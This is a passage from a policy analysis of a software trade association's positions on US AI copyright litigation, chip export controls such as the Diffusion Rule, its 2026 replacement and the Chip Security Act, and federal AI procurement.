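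In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use, because it served a highly similar purpose and ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. The decision benefits publishers of specialist databases, including those in SIIA's membership, because it protects them from a rival that trains a substitute on their material.

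The ruling's implications for general-purpose models are less clear. ROSS's system did not generate text and only retrieved passages from court opinions, which anyone may use freely, so developers can argue that their models are far more transformative. Rights holders can answer that ROSS lost even though its product never showed users a headnote, a result that is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's narrow view of market harm. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect litigants to test the decision's reach almost immediately.

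The Third Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in New York or California, where the main cases against language model developers are. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reports that the legality of training on copyrighted work was still unsettled on 5 November. The New York litigation is moving toward a decision on whether a trial is needed. The judge there can consider the government's arguments and the Third Circuit's ruling but does not have to follow either.

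## Export controls and government use of AI

Export controls are federal limits on sending goods or technology abroad. For AI, they apply mainly to advanced chips, which developers need by the thousand to train large models. Companies need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship a controlled chip abroad. In March 2025, companies had two months before they had to comply with a much broader set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule.

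### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. Earlier controls had concentrated on China and a limited group of other countries. The new rule extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers:

- A small group of close allies could buy chips with few limits.
- Most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import. The basic cap equaled about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country through 2027.
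- Countries that the United States considers a security risk, including China and Russia, could not buy the chips at all.

The middle tier contained more than 150 countries, including some NATO allies and EU members, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Rep. McCormick. A US cloud company could apply for standing approval to build data centers in those countries, but only if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. The rule also restricted exports of some model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model.

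Cloud companies objected to the rule because they need chips wherever they build data centers. CCIA (2025), the computer and communications trade association, said the rule would significantly affect US firms' ability to deploy advanced chips abroad. Chipmakers stood to lose sales. Their association called the rule "flawed" in April and asked BIS to rethink it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

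TechNet raised a practical objection in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), pointing out that exporters would have to add up global sales data, including data from foreign competitors. TechNet preferred security agreements between governments, under which a country could get more computing power in return for protecting it.

### SIIA's case against broad controls

SIIA opposed the rule before it was final. It joined TechNet, CCIA and two other associations in a letter warning the Biden administration that the draft could alienate allies and drive them to other suppliers. According to SIIA's summary, the associations also said that the rule would be hard to enforce and that officials had not consulted industry properly. The summary is undated, but the letter is almost certainly the one that CCIA says it joined with four other associations in December 2024.

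In its transition memo that month, SIIA accepted controls on China's access to high-end chips and chipmaking equipment. It opposed controls on AI models and cloud services, saying such controls would be unworkable and give China "a leg-up". In its January priorities, SIIA also said the government should not try to control "AI diffusion".

The only account of SIIA's argument in the March submission is one sentence by American Action Forum, a think tank. According to that sentence, SIIA stressed diplomacy, described AI as a tool for US influence, and warned that heavy-handed controls might harm American competitiveness more than they harmed adversaries. The think tank does not specify which controls SIIA considered heavy-handed, though SIIA's January priorities make the Diffusion Rule an obvious candidate.

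A letter that SIIA signed on 12 March makes clearer what it meant by diplomacy. In the letter, published by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025), fourteen business groups asked President Trump for an AI Action Plan that included a strategy for opening foreign markets. They wanted US companies to be able to meet demand for computing power in developing countries, so that those countries would not turn to Chinese providers. They also asked the government to resist foreign rules that force companies to store data locally or disclose their source code. The letter does not mention the Diffusion Rule.

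### What other respondents wanted

OpenAI proposed keeping a tiered system but changing its terms. Under its plan for "exporting democratic AI", the government would promote American AI in allied countries and restrict access for adversaries, chiefly China. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* describes this as tighter controls on China and looser ones on democracies. SIIA also wanted to treat China differently from other countries, but its January objection to controls on diffusion seems to rule out a worldwide system of tiers.

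Anthropic wanted stricter controls on advanced chips and fewer loopholes. Google and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for balance, and both suggested modernizing BIS and giving it more resources so that it could stop smuggling. This was useful because export controls do little if the agency in charge cannot check where the chips went. Industry could also easily support it, since better enforcement mostly burdens companies that break the rules.

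Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, took the position closest to SIIA's on AI models. It said export controls on open-source models would be heavy-handed and hurt American competition, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025).

### The security case for strict controls

Supporters of strict controls are concerned about the military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis, weapons development and cyberattacks. A rival that cannot get enough chips will find it harder to build the most capable systems. But China can easily evade controls that apply only to it if buyers in other countries can resell the chips or rent them out, so supporters of the Diffusion Rule wanted limits on those countries too.

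Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration about the replacement rule. They asked it to keep the incentives for companies to hold most of their frontier training capacity in the United States. They also wanted strong security requirements for data centers overseas.

SIIA argued that export controls would send buyers to other suppliers. This is a serious objection over the long term, because a country that builds its data centers around another supplier's chips and software may not switch back. In the short term, the objection depends on whether China can make enough good chips to sell abroad, and none of the summaries of SIIA's position provides evidence on that. SIIA also had no clear answer to the problem of companies renting chips through the cloud. If the government controls chip exports but not cloud services, a Chinese company can train a model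 on chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import.

### The rule's withdrawal and its replacement

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. This was a win for industry, but the terms of the new rule were still unknown. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists several possibilities, including targeted controls on Southeast Asia and a stricter worldwide system without tiers.

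Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the Action Plan, published in July, as using export controls both to make the United States the dominant supplier and to constrain China. Anthropic welcomed the plan but called for "maintaining strong export controls". The White House included Anthropic's statement in its collection of praise for the plan.

That month SIIA wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick with its requests for the replacement. SIIA told members that its main request was a temporary program to make it easier for companies to send chips to their own data centers overseas, which counts as an export even though the chips don't change owner. It argued that faster approval would help US cloud and AI companies compete. This request was much narrower than SIIA's general opposition to controls on diffusion. It would also be easier for BIS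 to grant, because chips that stay with an American company are less likely to reach a smuggler.

BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after it dropped its plans to enforce it. The rule that did this also introduced new controls, which BIS (2026) said would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the two main changes.

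The first concerns remote access. Wherever the data center is, an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold. BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a large customer across several sites. The control also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.

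The second change requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report the transactions.

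| SIIA's position | Rules since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No export controls on AI models (December 2024) | BIS has removed the control on model weights |
| No export controls on cloud computing (December 2024) | Chips need a license if they give Chinese companies significant remote access |
| No controls on "AI diffusion" (January 2025) | The worldwide tiers are gone, but five more countries need licenses |
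| Easier transfers of a company's own chips abroad (July 2025) | Qualifying US companies are exempt from the five-country requirement |

SIIA did well on models and on transfers within companies, but lost on cloud computing, where BIS has used its power over chips to restrict how data centers use them. The exemption for US companies resembles SIIA's July 2025 request, but it is permanent and takes a different form. Large cloud companies also had strong reasons to ask for it themselves.

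BIS also put the 2026 rule into effect before taking comments, although SIIA had complained in 2024 about a lack of consultation. Companies and associations have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Data centers that already provide significant computing power to the affected companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements can be contested, so the rule may still change.

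### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 so that chips could be found after leaving the country. The bill would make the Commerce Department require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Companies would also have to report tampering or diversion, according to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025).

One way to check where a chip is is a "ping", in which the chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay shows the greatest distance the chip could be from the server. This could show that a chip registered in Singapore is not there, though it cannot give an exact address.

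SIIA raised concerns about the bill in a July 2025 blog post, but its newsletter does not explain them. Seven other trade associations detailed their objections in a 21 July letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Punchbowl News (2025) published. They argued that nobody had tested location tracking on tens of millions of chips and that it could create new security weaknesses. They also noted that some data centers have no internet connection, so their chips could not answer a ping. They asked for more enforcement money and for a NIST study of whether tracking would work. SIIA did not sign this letter, so its reasons may have been different.

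CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the commercial objection that foreign buyers may avoid chips they think Washington can monitor. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The objection is close to SIIA's wider warning about driving customers away.

SIIA's position was a little awkward because it had just praised the Action Plan for supporting controls to prevent diversion, and the plan directed agencies to explore location verification. SIIA could reasonably support exploring the technology and still oppose a law requiring it, but it would then need another way to find smuggled chips.

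The bill's sponsors say the smuggling methods in past cases show why enforcement needs new tools, though they concede in a letter from Sen. Cotton's office that "no tool is foolproof". Johnson's article indicates the possible scale of the smuggling. It cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

The objection that tracking is infeasible has weakened since 2025. The chip industry's association still called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and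 Nvidia did not confirm it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that lets Commerce choose among several methods, including on-site audits. Audits would work in a data center with no internet connection, which addresses one of the associations' main objections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues by contrast that the bill is now too weak, because Commerce would have up to a year to require the mechanisms and "periodic" audits might give a smuggler time to move incriminating items off-site.

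In July lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export control measures to the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, and a final text was due in December.

### The AI exports program

The administration also adopted something close to SIIA's argument for promoting AI exports. One of the July 2025 executive orders created a program to export "full-stack" American AI, a package of chips, data centers, models and applications that a group of companies sells together. The Commerce Department requested comments on how companies should form these groups, which foreign markets to choose, what federal support to offer and how national security rules should apply (Federal Register, 2025).

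Comments on the AI export RFI were originally due on 28 November. SIIA and other trade groups asked for more time, according to CTA's *Coalition Letter Requesting Extension of AI Export RFI*, and SIIA filed its comments in December. CCIA (2025) also filed that month and asked for a flexible strategy covering infrastructure, services and devices. Flexibility matters particularly to software companies because a program built around complete packages could favor the few firms that can assemble one.

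The program fits SIIA's view of AI as a tool of influence, but it does not replace export controls. A company that wins federal support for a project in Malaysia must still comply with the November 2026 rule.

### Federal adoption and procurement

SIIA's newsletter lists federal AI adoption among the submission's priorities without giving details. In December 2024 and again in January 2025, SIIA had asked the government to:

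- use "agile" procurement, which generally means buying in small stages and adjusting as the work goes on;
- set interoperability standards, so that systems from different suppliers work together;
- combine government and commercial cloud services;
- stop agencies from duplicating one another's work on AI;
- keep the Chief AI Officers who direct each agency's use of the technology.

The last request was urgent because agencies had appointed these officers under President Biden's AI policy, and President Trump had revoked the main order behind it. SIIA also wanted federal networks to use several vendors, mainly for security. This would reduce the damage from a flaw in one company's product and help software companies trying to win business from an established supplier.

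According to the newsletter in which SIIA summarized its submission, it joined other groups in March 2025 in supporting the SAMOSA Act, a bill that would require independent reviews of how agencies manage their software. The bill addressed the same problem of duplication, since agencies that know what software they own are less likely to buy it again.

SIIA was more cautious when it commented on AI procurement to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) during the Biden administration. It emphasized transparency and matching the rules to the risk, and suggested using existing standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. Its later requests were mostly about speed and efficiency, which suited the Trump administration's efforts to cut costs.

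Other respondents also wanted agencies to use more AI. BSA described adoption as a way to make the government more efficient, but asked for it to be "trustworthy and secure". The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025) gives more detail on how to organize adoption. The center wanted agencies to write adoption strategies for particular sectors, and a fully funded National AI Initiative Office to promote AI across the government. It also named areas to modernize, including healthcare, disaster response and supply chains. SIIA relied on officers within each agency, while the center emphasized a central office more. The two approaches are compatible, though a central office is better placed to notice when two agencies are building the same thing.

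Many of these groups represent companies that sell to the government, and they had little reason to dwell on the risks. By contrast, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that government AI could leak data or give hackers bigger targets, and wanted agencies to test systems before and after putting them into use, according to American Action Forum.

SIIA soon got much of what it wanted. In April 2025 OMB issued two memos that replaced the Biden administration's guidance. In M-25-21, OMB told agencies to keep or appoint a Chief AI Officer. In M-25-22, it set procurement rules that favor competition and American-made AI, told agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor, and barred vendors from training their public models on an agency's non-public data without consent. SIIA's comments probably had little to do with this, because the President had ordered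 OMB in January to revise the guidance, before OSTP asked for comments.

The Action Plan then called for a formal Chief AI Officer Council to coordinate adoption across agencies. It also proposed a procurement "toolbox" under the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, so that agencies could choose from a common set of models. Both measures could reduce the duplication SIIA had complained about.

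One of the administration's July orders requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", a condition SIIA had not asked for. SIIA reported the order to its members without praising or criticizing it. In January it had defended private companies' First Amendment right to make editorial decisions, which could include a developer's choices about how a model answers political questions. But the order governs only what agencies buy, and the government has more freedom to set terms as a customer than as a regulator.

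Neutrality is also hard to test because people disagree about which answers are neutral. In December 2025 OMB told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and gave them until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must provide documents such as a model's acceptable use policy and a summary of its training and limitations, so compliance depends largely on disclosure.
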